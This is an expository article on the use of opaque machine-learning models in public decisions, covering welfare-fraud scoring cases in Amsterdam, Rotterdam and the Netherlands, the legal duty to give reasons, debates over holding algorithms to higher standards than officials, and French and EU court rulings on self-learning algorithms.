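# Black-Box Models in Public Decision-Making: Interpretability, Legal Justification and Social Acceptance

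## What is a black-box model, and what counts as a public decision?

A black-box model is a computer model whose learned rule even experts cannot follow from input to output. Public bodies use such models, alongside much simpler ones, to help decide who receives a benefit, whose tax return to inspect, or which travellers to question at the border. Administrative law in most democracies requires these bodies to give reasons for such decisions. Deep learning, a form of machine learning that uses many-layered networks, makes that requirement hard to meet. A network's behaviour depends on millions or more learned numbers, so nobody can state in full why it produced a particular output. Lawyers, computer scientists and scholars of public administration disagree about how much this matters. Some argue that a state that cannot trace its own decisions cannot govern lawfully. Others answer that officials'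 minds are opaque too, and that societies have long acted on statistics, laboratory tests and expert reports that few people could check.

### Decisions about one person

A public decision is a decision by a state body about the rights, duties or interests of a particular person, such as whether to grant them a benefit or a visa, how much tax they owe, whether the police search them, how long a sentence they serve, or which school takes their child. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* has a similar definition of an administrative decision, which covers any decision that could affect a person's legal rights, privileges or interests. Its examples include opening an investigation into someone's conduct.

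Many government models pick out people for scrutiny without granting or refusing anything. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes one such model, which the city tried out on welfare applications in 2023. Flagged applications were not automatically rejected, but an investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home.

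General policy is different because it affects many people without judging anyone's case, as when a parliament sets the level of a benefit or a ministry decides how many inspectors to hire. Scoring models involve both policy and individual decisions. Amsterdam sent every application with a score above 0.56 to an investigator. Choosing 0.56 was policy, and applying it to one application was a decision about one person. An applicant who objects to a flag may dispute either the threshold or its application to their case.

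Automation also comes in degrees. A decision is fully automated when the system makes it alone, and partly automated when the system contributes something along the way. The Canadian directive takes a broad view of the second case. A score, recommendation or summary on an officer's screen brings the system within the rules, even if the officer makes the final decision. Software that merely applies a clear legal criterion, such as a minimum age of 18, stays outside, because it replaces no judgement. (The directive is narrower than the idea of a public decision, since the Canada Revenue Agency's founding statute exempts it, and a tax assessment is plainly a decision about one person.)

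### One claim, two models

Suppose a welfare agency cannot investigate every claim, so it uses a model to choose which ones to check. One claimant moved house two months ago, and the bank account on her form also appears on another open claim. In the first version of this example, the agency scores claims with a three-line points table and flags any that reach five points.

| Fact about the claim | Points |
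|---|---|
| The bank account also appears on another open claim | 4 |
| Reported income differs from the employer's record by more than 10 percent | 3 |
| The claimant moved in the past six months | 2 |

She has six points, so the agency flags her claim. Anyone can redo the sum and see that without the shared account she would have had two points and passed. This model is interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation.

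In the second version, the agency uses a deep network it trained on past claims that investigators marked as correct or incorrect. The calculation for her claim is as follows.

1. Software turns the claim into a list of, say, 300 numbers: her age, the months at her address, a 1 if the bank account appears elsewhere and a 0 if it does not.
2. The first layer of the network has 1,000 units. Each unit multiplies every one of the 300 numbers by a weight of its own, adds up the products and a constant, and passes on the total if it is positive or a zero if it is negative. In symbols, a unit computes h = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₀x₃₀₀).
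3. A second layer of 1,000 units does the same with the outputs of the first layer, and a third layer does the same with the outputs of the second.
4. A final unit adds up the last 1,000 outputs, again with weights, into a single number z, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).
5. The score comes out at 0.83. The agency flags everything above 0.7, so it flags her claim.

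The software, rather than a person, set the weights during training, starting from random numbers. It scored the past claims, measured how far the scores were from the investigators' findings, worked out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusted each one slightly in that direction. It repeated these steps many thousands of times. A network of the size described has about 2.3 million weights and constants.

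The agency could print all the weights and constants alongside her 300 inputs. The printout would contain everything that produced the 0.83, but nobody could tell from it why her claim scored high. For example, a unit might have a weight of 2 for a shared account, a weight of 1.5 for a recent move and a constant of −3. A shared account alone brings the total to −1, so the unit passes on zero. A recent move alone also gives zero, but both together give 0.5. A recent move therefore raises this unit's output only if the claimant also has a shared account. In the full network, thousands of such units feed into one another, and the effect of a recent move can vary with all 299 other entries. A unit also need not correspond to a concept with a name, such as "unstable housing", because training adjusts the weights only to lower the error.

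### Which kinds of opacity disclosure can cure

The sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three sources of opacity in a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*. The first is secrecy, as when a company protects its trade secrets or an agency fears that people will game a rule they can read. The second is a lack of technical literacy, since most of the people a model affects cannot read code. The third is the way models learn, because a procedure that adjusts very many numbers at once need not produce steps that match human reasoning. Burrell illustrated this with a small network that recognises handwritten digits. A person might describe a digit by its strokes and loops, but the network's internal units did not divide the task into parts that people would recognise.

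Disclosure removes secrecy by definition. It helps with illiteracy only if a skilled person reads the material on the public's behalf. It cannot remove the third kind, because a skilled reader with complete access still faces the same 2.3 million numbers.

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by fraud risk, and it investigated about 1,000 of the highest-ranked each year. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how reporters spent nearly two years obtaining the source code, the list of variables and the trained model file. They also found the training data, which the city had accidentally left in a file of charts. The model took 315 inputs and added up the results of 500 decision trees, each with at most nine questions. Although the reporters had all this material and the model was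 not a deep network, they learned what it did by experiment. For example, they made two copies of the data, set everyone to male in one and female in the other, and compared the resulting scores. They ran similar tests on all 315 variables.

Scores were higher for women, parents, young people and people with poor Dutch, among others. The reporters found this by testing how the score responded when one fact changed. Disclosure was useful, since without it nobody outside the city would have known about these differences. But even with the file published, the model's 500 trees were not a rule that a welfare recipient or a judge could read.

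### Where different systems fall

"AI" in government can mean anything from a points table to a chatbot. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) propose five types in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*. They distinguish two types only where the technical difference changes what officials, auditors or citizens can do.

| Type | Where the rule comes from | Can an expert follow it? | Example |
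|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-coded | People write it | Usually, though thousands of interacting rules can defeat a reader | Benefit eligibility systems in Florida, Texas and California |
| Glass-box | Software learns it from data | Yes | Allegheny County's child-welfare score, a logistic regression |
| Black-box | Software learns it from data for one task | No | Face recognition |
| General-purpose | A supplier trains a model on broad data; others adapt it | No | New York City's MyCity chatbot |
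| Agentic | A general-purpose model with tools to act over many steps | No | The planned version of Estonia's Bürokratt assistant |

"Glass-box system" is another name for an interpretable model. General-purpose systems, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are a type of black-box system, and agentic systems are usually general-purpose. The welfare agency's points table is hand-coded if officials chose the points and glass-box if software derived them from past claims, although the table would look the same either way. Rystrøm and colleagues classify random forests as black-box systems, and Rotterdam's model belongs in the same category because it also combines many decision trees.

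Glass-box and black-box models differ by degree. A regression with thousands of variables can be inspected in principle, but in practice nobody can follow it. Language models bring a different kind of change because they move control outside the agency. An outside company has chosen the training data and built the model, and the agency may be tempted to rely on the company's general test results instead of testing the system on its own task. The MyCity chatbot, for instance, wrongly told business owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A language model also produces fluent text about its own output, which readers can easily take for an explanation whether or not it reflects how the model produced that output.

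These distinctions affect how much readers can trust the research. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in public administration from 2019 to 2025. They could not identify the type of system in 50 of the papers, and 41 percent of the 91 drew conclusions broader than the system they studied could support. Nineteen papers dealt with black-box systems, eleven with general-purpose ones and none with agents. Selecting by citations favours older work, which probably explains part of the shortage of papers on general-purpose systems and agents. Still, a claim about how "AI" affects citizens may rest on evidence about a system quite unlike a deep network.

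### Cause, explanation and justification

The question "why did the agency flag this claim?" can be answered with a cause, an explanation or a justification. The cause is the inputs, weights and arithmetic that produced the output. An explanation is an account of the cause that a person can understand, and it may be partial or mistaken. A justification is the legal and factual grounds that make the decision right, such as a statute that permits investigation under certain conditions and evidence that this claim meets them.

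The points table makes a decision's cause and explanation fairly easy to give, but not its justification, as the Dutch student-grant agency DUO found out. From 2012 to 2023, DUO used a hand-written formula to look for students who falsely claimed to live away from their parents. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) prints it in full. The formula adds a correction for mismatched age records to a base figure for age and distance from the parental home, then multiplies the sum by a factor for the type of education. A 21-year-old student who lives between five and ten kilometres from the parental home and needs no correction has a base figure of 55. At the lowest vocational level, the factor is 1.2 and the score is 66, which counts as high risk. At university, the factor is 0.8 and the score is 44, which counts as medium risk.

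The formula is easy to follow, yet a spokesperson for the education minister conceded in NL Times' *Dutch education agency indirectly discriminated against students with diverse background* (2024) that citizens can expect the government to substantiate its criteria, and that it had not done so. The formula also affected groups unequally. In the 2014 data, Holstege and colleagues found a cluster of mostly vocational students living near their parents, half of whom the formula rated high risk, compared with 3 percent in a cluster made up entirely of university students. They estimated that 41 percent of the first cluster had a non-European migration background, compared with 10 percent of the second. The government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation.

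The position is reversed for the deep network. People can explain only approximately why the score was 0.83, but an investigator who opens the file and sees the shared bank account has a ground for going further and can state it. Much of the dispute about black-box models is over whether having such a ground is enough. Those who think the worry is overrated can argue that the law requires sound grounds, and that the shared account is one, whatever drew the investigator to the file. Others can reply that some causes make a decision improper even when good grounds exist. If the claimant's first language raised her score, the agency singled her out in a way that equality law may forbid, and it may not have investigated other people with shared accounts. An agency that cannot inspect the cause will have trouble ruling out possible discrimination, and it is hard for a claimant to object to a cause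 she knows nothing about.

An agency's normative legitimacy is also distinct from its social acceptance. Normative legitimacy is the right to decide, which depends on things like legal authority, fair procedure and respect for people's rights. Social acceptance is people's belief that the agency has that right. A survey in which most respondents trust a welfare algorithm is evidence of acceptance, but it does not show whether the agency ought to be using the algorithm. DUO's formula scored more than 350,000 students, and its unequal effects went unnoticed for over ten years, but the lack of protest in that time did not justify it. An agency can also have legitimacy without acceptance, as when a claimant resents an investigation that the law permits and the evidence supports.

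## Why must public decisions come with reasons, and do human officials really give them?

Suppose the welfare agency suspends payments to the claimant with the shared bank account. It could write to her that the account on her form also appears on another open claim, and that the regulations allow a suspension while it finds out why. It could instead write that her claim scored 0.83 and the limit is 0.7. Both letters would be accurate, but only the first gives a reason that she could answer or a judge could check against the law.

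### What an unexplained score takes away

An official who must explain in writing why someone's payments were suspended has to look in the file for a reason, and may find none. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, quote an English appeal judge who said that the duty to give reasons "concentrates the mind" and makes a decision more likely to rest on the evidence. A score weakens that pressure, because the official can write "your claim scored 0.83" without opening the file.

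Reasons also give the claimant something to dispute. If she knows about the shared account, she can show that a clerk mistyped a digit, or that the other claim is her sister's and the two of them bank together. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes an automated assessment for state-provided care with a field for foot problems. An assessor recorded that one person had none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone who read "no foot problems" in a decision letter could correct it at once, but a person who received only the final score would not know to look for a mistake.

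A court needs an agency's reasons to judge whether its decision was lawful. A welfare statute, for example, lets the agency act on some facts, and equality law forbids it to act on others. Judges can check a stated reason against both laws and the evidence, but they can't do this with an unexplained score. Deeks (2019), in *Judicial Demand for Explainable AI*, suggests that if American judges ask agencies to explain their algorithms, agency heads will insist on explainable tools before any lawsuit arrives. A judge who uses a risk score in sentencing also has reason to ask how it works, because she must justify the sentence and a higher court may reverse it.

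Reasons also show everyone else how the state uses its power. Over many cases, the stated grounds show the agency's policy in practice. Journalists and voters can see that it suspends people over shared accounts, and they can object if they think that is too harsh. From a list of scores, they could learn how many people the agency suspended but not why.

Some lawyers think the state owes people reasons even when the reasons would change nothing. Sarid and Ben-Zvi quote the legal scholar Jerry Mashaw, who wrote that unreasoned authority treats a person as "a mere object" of the law or political power. On this view, the claimant loses something even if the score is right, because she could have understood the grounds and nobody gave them to her. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, accept that explanation has inherent value, but add that this value is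 hard to weigh against accuracy or fairness and gives little guidance about which kind of explanation would be enough.

### What the law requires

*Thoughts on the Black Box* (Slosser, 2022) describes what European lawyers call the duty to give reasons (*Begründung* in German, *motivation* in French, *begrundelse* in Danish) as an obligation on public bodies to provide the legal basis for their decisions. The EU treaties require reasons for the Union's own legal acts, and national laws require agencies to give them, usually with exceptions. Sweden, for instance, waives the duty when reasons are clearly unnecessary. England has no general duty, although its courts increasingly expect reasons unless the agency can justify withholding them.

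In practice the duty can require little. According to Slosser, a person who is refused a social benefit would usually receive a standard text with the rules, a vague statement that the information she provided did not fit the criteria, and instructions for reapplying or appealing. Officials very rarely say how much weight each criterion had. The duty also normally applies to the decision that changes someone's legal position, not to every step before it. The agency would have to give the claimant reasons for suspending her payments, but it might not have to give any for opening an investigation, which is the step where Amsterdam, Rotterdam and DUO used their models.

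US law reaches a similar result in two ways. The constitutional right to due process entitles people to a fair procedure before the government takes away certain interests, such as welfare benefits. That procedure normally includes notice of the grounds and a chance to answer them. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs federal agencies, also allows courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary or capricious". A decision may fail this test if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend it to consider or ignored an important aspect of the problem. Courts judge the decision by the agency's reasons at the time, so its lawyers cannot defend it with grounds they think of later.

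Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that these doctrines demand less explanation than critics of black-box models tend to assume. Courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error, and the cost of further safeguards, so it counts in a model's favour if it makes fewer errors than officials. When courts review a decision for arbitrariness, they look for a rational link between the agency's goal and its method, and they tend to defer to agencies on technical questions. On this account, an agency can justify a model by explaining what it is meant to predict, what data went into it and how well it did in tests, without tracing how it reached a particular output.

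Sarid and Ben-Zvi doubt that information about a model's design can replace reasons for a decision. They imagine an official who refuses someone a benefit and, when the applicant asks why, explains only who appointed her, under which laws, and how carefully she avoids bias. The applicant would still not know the reason for the refusal.

A defender of the model could answer that agencies sometimes act properly without direct reasons. An official facing uncertainty may follow a precautionary principle, or decide quickly because delay would be worse. Philosophers call these second-order reasons, meaning reasons for how to act when the direct ones are missing or hard to use. Sarid and Ben-Zvi reply that this defence applies when no direct reasons remain, whereas a score of 0.83 implies that some feature of the claim makes fraud likely, and the agency acts on that feature without being able to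 identify it. They treat the missing reason as a drawback that better predictions may outweigh, so they do not conclude that agencies must give up such models. They suggest that the drawback is smaller where a statute expressly authorises the model, because the official can then show how using it fulfils her legal duty.

Coglianese and Lehr's argument is most convincing for choices such as where to send factory inspectors, since no one loses an entitlement and results can be counted. It is weaker when an agency takes away a benefit, because the claimant needs to know the grounds to answer them, and a report on the model's test results does not include them.

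### The publicity principle

Democratic theory offers an argument for giving reasons that does not depend on any country's legal doctrine. The philosopher Thomas Christiano argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that justice requires institutions to treat people as equals and requires that people be able to see that they do. He starts from the fact that people disagree about what justice demands, make mistakes about it, and misread other people's interests in ways that suit their own. Each person therefore has good cause to wonder whether an institution's idea of equal treatment really includes her, and she can settle the doubt only if she can check.

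Publicity in this sense requires that someone with normal abilities who makes a reasonable effort can confirm that the institution treats her as an equal. It does not require full transparency. A court may close its doors to protect a child, for example.

For an agency, giving reasons means showing the link from the statute, through the facts of the case, to the decision. Agencies derive their authority from carrying out what an elected legislature has decided, and citizens need to see this link to tell whether they are doing so. An unexplained score breaks the link even when the outcome is correct. Similarly, a judge who convicted by tossing a coin would wrong even a guilty defendant, because the verdict would have no connection with the evidence.

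Not every step in a decision needs a reason, however. A police officer who compares a driver's face with the photograph on a licence cannot explain how she recognises him, and nobody expects her to. If a camera took over that step, the driver would lose no explanation. Sarid and Ben-Zvi exempt face recognition from their criticism because a person can look at the two pictures and check the match. Nobody can check a welfare claim's score of 0.83 that way. The publicity argument therefore applies most strongly where a model replaces a judgement that officials used to give reasons for. Someone who thinks authority is legitimate purely because it produces good results could reject the argument and accept an opaque model that was accurate enough.

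Sarid and Ben-Zvi also worry about the cumulative effect of many unexplained decisions. The sociologist Max Weber called modern life "disenchanted", meaning that people believe they could find out how the things around them work if they wished, even if they never try. That belief would be false of a state that relied widely on models nobody can explain. Sarid and Ben-Zvi call this result "re-enchantment". They present it as a danger rather than a prediction, and concede that it is hard to say how many unexplained decisions would bring it about.

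### Rules that people can read but not make sense of

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints that critics of algorithms often conflate. A model is inscrutable if its rules are so complex, numerous and interdependent that nobody can follow them. It is nonintuitive if people can see which facts it relies on but cannot sensibly explain why those facts should matter. They test for inscrutability by asking whether a person could work through the model in her head, a test the deep network fails. A model is easier to work through when its output changes steadily with each input, always moves in the same direction, makes no sudden jumps and depends on only a few facts.

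The points table passes, but it could still be nonintuitive. If software added a fourth line giving three points to any claim filed between two and four in the morning, the claimant could read the line and redo the sum. But she still could not tell whether the hour has anything to do with fraud, or whether the line mostly affects nurses and cleaners who come home late.

The two problems need different remedies. A clear description of the rule solves inscrutability, but the line about night-time claims needs an explanation of why the rule is what it is. Selbst and Barocas think that explanation has to come from the model's history, including the data its developers chose and the alternatives they rejected. Without it, people rely on intuition, which is good at catching plainly bad rules, such as one that penalises foreign surnames, and readily approves rules that sound familiar. Intuition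 helps little with patterns that are real but surprising, and agencies often want machine learning because it finds them.

Requiring models to use only causes would not remove the difficulty, because the causes of human behaviour can be just as surprising as correlations. Selbst and Barocas were writing mainly about private companies, such as lenders, but the point matters more for public bodies, which have to connect the facts they use with the purpose of a statute. The Dutch government failed to do this for DUO's formula, even though the formula was readable.

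### Does a forecast judge the individual?

A related objection is that a statistical score describes what happened with other people who resemble the claimant, not the claimant herself. A court would want a measurement of a driver's own speed before fining her for speeding. No court would fine her because she owns a sports car and owners of sports cars often speed.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* draws on the legal scholar Frederick Schauer to show that judging someone as an individual can still involve generalizing from a group. Suppose an insurer charges a skilled driver more because she has a red sports car. She wants to be judged as an individual, so she lets the insurer install a device that records how she drives. The insurer now knows more about her, but it can interpret the recording only by comparing it with those of other drivers and counting their accidents. Her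 legitimate complaint was therefore that the insurer had ignored a relevant fact, not that it had generalized. Even that complaint has limits, because collecting every relevant fact would be expensive and would intrude on people's privacy.

An agency might use a score in different kinds of decisions. When it chooses which claims to check, it does not yet know what it will find, so any method of choosing is a kind of forecast. When it decides whether a claimant committed fraud, it must establish what she did, and her resemblance to past offenders does not establish that. Bail and parole are harder because the law requires the judge to predict what a person will do, and there is no fact yet to discover. In those cases, the person can fairly insist that the court consider her particular circumstances, but an automated form with fixed fields may leave no place to describe them.

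### The argument from a double standard

The arguments so far assume that human officials provide what the model cannot. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, deny this. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects their argument but sets it out in three lines:

1. Opaque AI decision-makers are at least as transparent as human ones.
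2. If so, the concern that opaque AI should be more transparent is mistaken.
3. Therefore the concern is mistaken.

To support the first line of argument, Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what something does: in terms of its physics, its design, or its beliefs and aims. A judge who says she refused parole because the prisoner had broken his conditions before is giving the third kind of explanation. Nobody asks how her brain weighed that fact, and neither she nor a neuroscientist could say. A regulator who insists on seeing a network's internal workings is asking for an explanation in terms of its design, which no official has ever had to give. Zerilli and colleagues support a right to explanation, but they think it should cover the kinds of thing people tell each other, such as which factors counted and what would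 have changed the outcome.

They also consider reasons for holding machines to a stricter standard. One is that a single model can affect millions of people. They answer that a supreme court does too, and that the standard should depend on the stakes, not on who or what decides. Another is that nobody can punish an algorithm. They reply that punishment exists to correct motives that machines do not have. The comparison with supreme courts helps them less than it seems, since these courts publish long opinions precisely because their rulings bind so many people. If the stakes set the standard, a model that scores every welfare claim in a country should also meet a high one.

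Günther and Kasirzadeh defend the double standard in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, arguing that some situations call for more transparency from algorithms than from people.

### How consistent and how truthful are human reasons?

*Refugee Roulette* (2007), by Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, compared asylum decisions by judges in the same US immigration courts. In Miami, one judge granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another to 88 percent. Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain a gap of that size, since judges in one court draw on broadly the same pool of cases. The legal scholar Stephen Legomsky responded that some inconsistency is unavoidable if judges are to be independent, and that the remedies could do more harm. Even if he is right to tolerate the gap, an applicant's chance of asylum can depend heavily on which judge hears the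 case.

A more famous but less solid study, Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), examined 1,112 parole rulings in Israel. The share of favourable rulings fell from about 65 percent at the start of a session to almost zero before a meal break, then returned to about 65 percent. The pattern is real, but hunger, which many readers took to be the cause, may have little to do with it. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard pointed out that the order of cases was not random. Prisoners without lawyers, who succeed less often, tended to come up last before a break. Favourable rulings also take more time, and Andreas Glöckner later showed by simulation that part of the drop could appear if judges avoided starting long cases shortly before a break.

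Other experiments test whether people know why they chose as they did. In the best-known one, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked 52 passers-by to pick the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Forty percent chose the pair on the far right and 12 percent the pair on the far left, yet nobody mentioned position as a reason. Newell and Shanks (2014) objected that people may have compared the pairs in turn and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. Position would then have affected the choice only indirectly, and someone who said "this pair seemed at least as good" would have been right about her own reasoning. Choosing stockings also differs greatly from deciding a claim, which involves a file, a statute and a possible appeal.

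Zerilli and colleagues add that people may accept a reason without caring whether it is good. They cite a 1978 experiment in which Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go first at a photocopier. When the person wanted to make five copies, 60 percent of people agreed without being given a reason. If the person added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93 percent agreed, about as many as for a real reason. When the person wanted to make twenty copies, 24 percent agreed whether they heard the empty reason or none, and 42 percent agreed when they heard the real one. People seem to listen more carefully when a request inconveniences them more, so the experiment is weak evidence about high-stakes decisions.

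People may also overestimate how well they understand each other. According to Young (2022), Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues argue that the public worries about opaque algorithms, but not about opaque judges or doctors, because it wrongly believes it understands how people decide. Overall, this research gives reasonable support to the claim that stated reasons are unreliable reports of what caused a decision. It does not show that stated reasons are usually false, and little of it covers officials who had to write their reasons down.

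### What people can be held to

Sarid and Ben-Zvi think the comparison with brains misses what the law requires. They distinguish the causes of an action from the reasons a person acted on. A lactose-intolerant woman might refuse a piece of cake because she wrongly thinks it contains milk. Something in her brain caused the refusal, but her reason was the belief about milk. A friend could discuss that belief with her and correct it, but a scan of her brain would not give the friend a belief to discuss. Courts likewise ask which considerations an official acted on. Sarid and Ben-Zvi argue that people usually know their own reasons and are not black boxes just because they sometimes lie or deceive themselves.

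That reply depends heavily on the word "usually", which the experiments call somewhat into question. But the case for requiring human reasons can hold even if officials don't fully know their own minds. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, argues that the law makes officials give reasons because they are inscrutable and prone to bias and error, not because anyone expects an accurate account of their thoughts.

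On this social account, a reason is something a person can be held to. Schauer argued in *Giving Reasons* (1995) that a reason is always more general than the decision it supports. An official who says "I suspended your payments because your account appears on another claim" implies that she would do the same to the next person with a shared account. The claimant's lawyer can check whether the account is shared, look for other claimants with shared accounts who kept their payments, and ask the official about the difference at a hearing. If the stated reason turns out to be a pretext, a court can reject it, as the US Supreme Court did in 2019 with the government's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census. These checks can work even if the official doesn't know what first made her suspicious.

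A deep network's score comes with no such commitment. Someone can compute that the shared account contributed most to the score of 0.83, but another claim with a shared account may score 0.2 because some of its other entries differ. Nobody has promised that the two claims will get similar scores, and there is no one to ask why they didn't.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?* also argues against comparing models with individual minds, because models in government mostly replace bureaucratic procedures, with their written rules, divided responsibilities and appeals. Societies built those procedures because single officials are biased and inconsistent, so the failings of individuals do little to justify removing the protections. The chapter also distinguishes decisions that are arbitrary because they are inconsistent from those that are arbitrary because they have no good basis,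 even if officials apply them consistently, as when a coach always picks runners by the colour of their shoes. Models are very consistent, and the asylum figures show how valuable that could be, but their decisions can still lack a good basis.

Zerilli and colleagues are right that real procedures often fall short of this picture. Rights of appeal are narrow, higher courts rarely overturn a judge's view of whether a witness was credible, and research suggests that pretrial publicity sways both judges and juries. Outsiders can also rerun a model with one fact changed, as reporters did with Rotterdam's, but no one can make a caseworker decide the same claim again with only the claimant's sex altered. An opaque model that outsiders can test may therefore be easier to check for bias across thousands of cases than a department of officials who can explain their decisions, but it is worse for a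 claimant who needs to know what she has to answer.

### Is opacity the real problem?

In *The black box problem revisited*, Brożek, Furman and colleagues (2023) argue that the debate has focused on the wrong part of the black-box problem, which they divide into opacity, strangeness, unpredictability and justification.

Brożek and colleagues dismiss concerns about opacity because scientists understand learning algorithms better than they understand minds. Engineers know how a network searches for patterns, even if they cannot say which pattern it used in a given case, whereas psychologists are still trying to work out how the mind finds patterns. That is true, but a claimant wants to know which pattern the agency applied to her, and Brożek and colleagues agree that nobody can tell her.

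To them, strangeness seems a deeper and more lasting problem. People readily understand each other in terms of beliefs, wishes and intentions, which makes human decisions look transparent when they are not. Algorithms do not fit this way of thinking, so their decisions feel alien even when they are good. Unpredictability adds to the discomfort. Nobody would object to an immensely complicated network that always added whole numbers up to 100 correctly, because people would expect its answers. But agencies want machine learning for answers they would not have expected, and surprises make people uneasy whatever their source.

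Brożek and colleagues accept the view that judges mostly decide by intuition and find their arguments afterwards. They infer that a decision can be justified without anyone knowing how it arose. They propose a system in which a learning component would suggest an outcome and a second component would use legal rules and logic to search for a sound justification. If the search failed, the system would reject or revise the suggestion. They conclude that the law need not demand more explanation from algorithms than from people, at least where the algorithms perform no worse.

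Slosser reaches a similar standard, "no more, no less" than the law requires of human officials, and suggests a way to test for it. A caseworker and a model would each draft a decision in the same case, and a senior official who did not know which was which would finalise the more convincing draft. Slosser limits the idea to routine written cases with many precedents, and admits that it could entrench the vague letters agencies send now. Another weakness is that a draft can be convincing without matching the case file, so the senior official would also have to check the facts.

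Both proposals fit the social account better than they might seem to. If an official examines the claim, finds a ground that the law recognises and signs it, she has made a commitment that the claimant can hold the agency to. What first drew attention to the claim matters less. The law already treats an anonymous tip this way, since a tip may start an investigation but does not prove anything.

However, the choice of whom to investigate can be discriminatory even when an investigator signs the reasons. Each claim has 300 entries, so an investigator who looks hard enough will find some irregularity in many honest files, and she could write a truthful letter to almost anyone whose file the network sent her. An investigator who chose files out of prejudice would produce the same letters, so the problem is not limited to machines. To discover the discrimination, the claimant would need to know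 how the agency had treated everyone else.

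## What have courts and legislatures said about models that cannot be explained?

Judges have seldom faced a model that nobody could explain. In most of the well-known cases, an explanation existed but a company or government withheld it. The French Constitutional Council (2018), the EU Court of Justice (2022) and the German Federal Constitutional Court (2023) have nevertheless written about learning systems whose results even their operators might be unable to trace. All three were reviewing what legislation would allow and did not examine a particular system in use, so it is debatable how far their statements apply.

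### Algorithms that revise their own rules

In 2018 the French parliament adapted the country's privacy law to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). One article of the new law allowed public bodies to make decisions about individuals by algorithm alone. A group of senators asked the Constitutional Council, which can review French statutes before they take effect, to strike the article down. They argued that an agency would give up its power to assess each person's situation. They also objected to self-learning algorithms that can revise the rules they apply. An agency using one, they said, would not know the rules behind its own decisions, so it could not meet the French legal requirement to publish regulations in advance.

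In decision 2018-765 DC, the Council upheld the article but read it narrowly. An algorithm may decide alone only under rules and criteria the agency has set beforehand. The agency must disclose that it used an algorithm and, on request, describe the algorithm's main characteristics. If it cannot describe them without revealing a protected secret, it may not rely on the algorithm alone. A person who appeals within the administration must get a new decision that does not rest only on the algorithm. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data on health or religion.

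The Council also held that an agency may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation. It reasoned that the agency must have enough command of the algorithm, and of any changes to it, to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case.

This conclusion is narrower than the reasoning behind it. The welfare agency's deep network learned its weights from past claims before anyone used it, and it does not change them while scoring new ones. Read literally, the conclusion does not apply to such a network, even if the agency retrains it every year, provided someone validates each new version. But the agency could not explain in detail why the claimant scored 0.83, and the Council expects such an explanation for any algorithm that decides alone. It is also doubtful whether officials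 have "set" criteria that consist of 2.3 million weights found by software. A lawyer could therefore argue that the decision also rules out black-box models with fixed weights. Neither reading applies to a network that only advises an official, because the whole passage concerns decisions by algorithm alone.

### Airline passengers and the right to a remedy

The EU's Passenger Name Record Directive of 2016 requires airlines to send booking data to national police units. Software compares every passenger's data with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are profiles of suspicious travel. Janneke Gerards's *Machine learning and profiling in the PNR system* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) quotes the European Commission's example of a passenger on a common drug-smuggling route who paid cash for a last-minute ticket. When the software finds a match, an officer reviews it and may pass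 it to other authorities. The Ligue des droits humains, a human rights group, challenged the Belgian law that implemented the directive, and the country's Constitutional Court referred the case to the EU Court of Justice.

*Transparency and Human Oversight of Automated Decisions in the Case Law* (Biltgen, 2024), a speech by a judge of the EU Court, reports that five out of six people flagged by the screening software in 2018 and 2019 were false matches. The Court upheld the directive but restricted it heavily. In paragraph 194 of its judgment, it held that the word "pre-determined" excludes machine learning systems that can change the assessment process, the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. Paragraph 195 adds a second ground. Because AI technology is opaque, people might be unable to find out why a program flagged a particular passenger. Using it could therefore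 deprive passengers of the effective judicial remedy that Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), the CJEU also held that such a remedy requires authorities to make sure a passenger can understand how the criteria and programs work, so that she can decide whether to go to court. Under paragraph 211, the reviewing court must be able to examine all the grounds and evidence, including the criteria and the operation of the programs. The passenger must have the same opportunity, except where state security is at risk.

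These requirements are directly relevant to the welfare claimant's case. A match selects a passenger for a closer look without imposing a penalty, just as the score of 0.83 selected her claim. National duties to give reasons often do not cover this selection step, but in passenger screening the Court looked beyond the officer's own reasons to what had first drawn the officer's attention.

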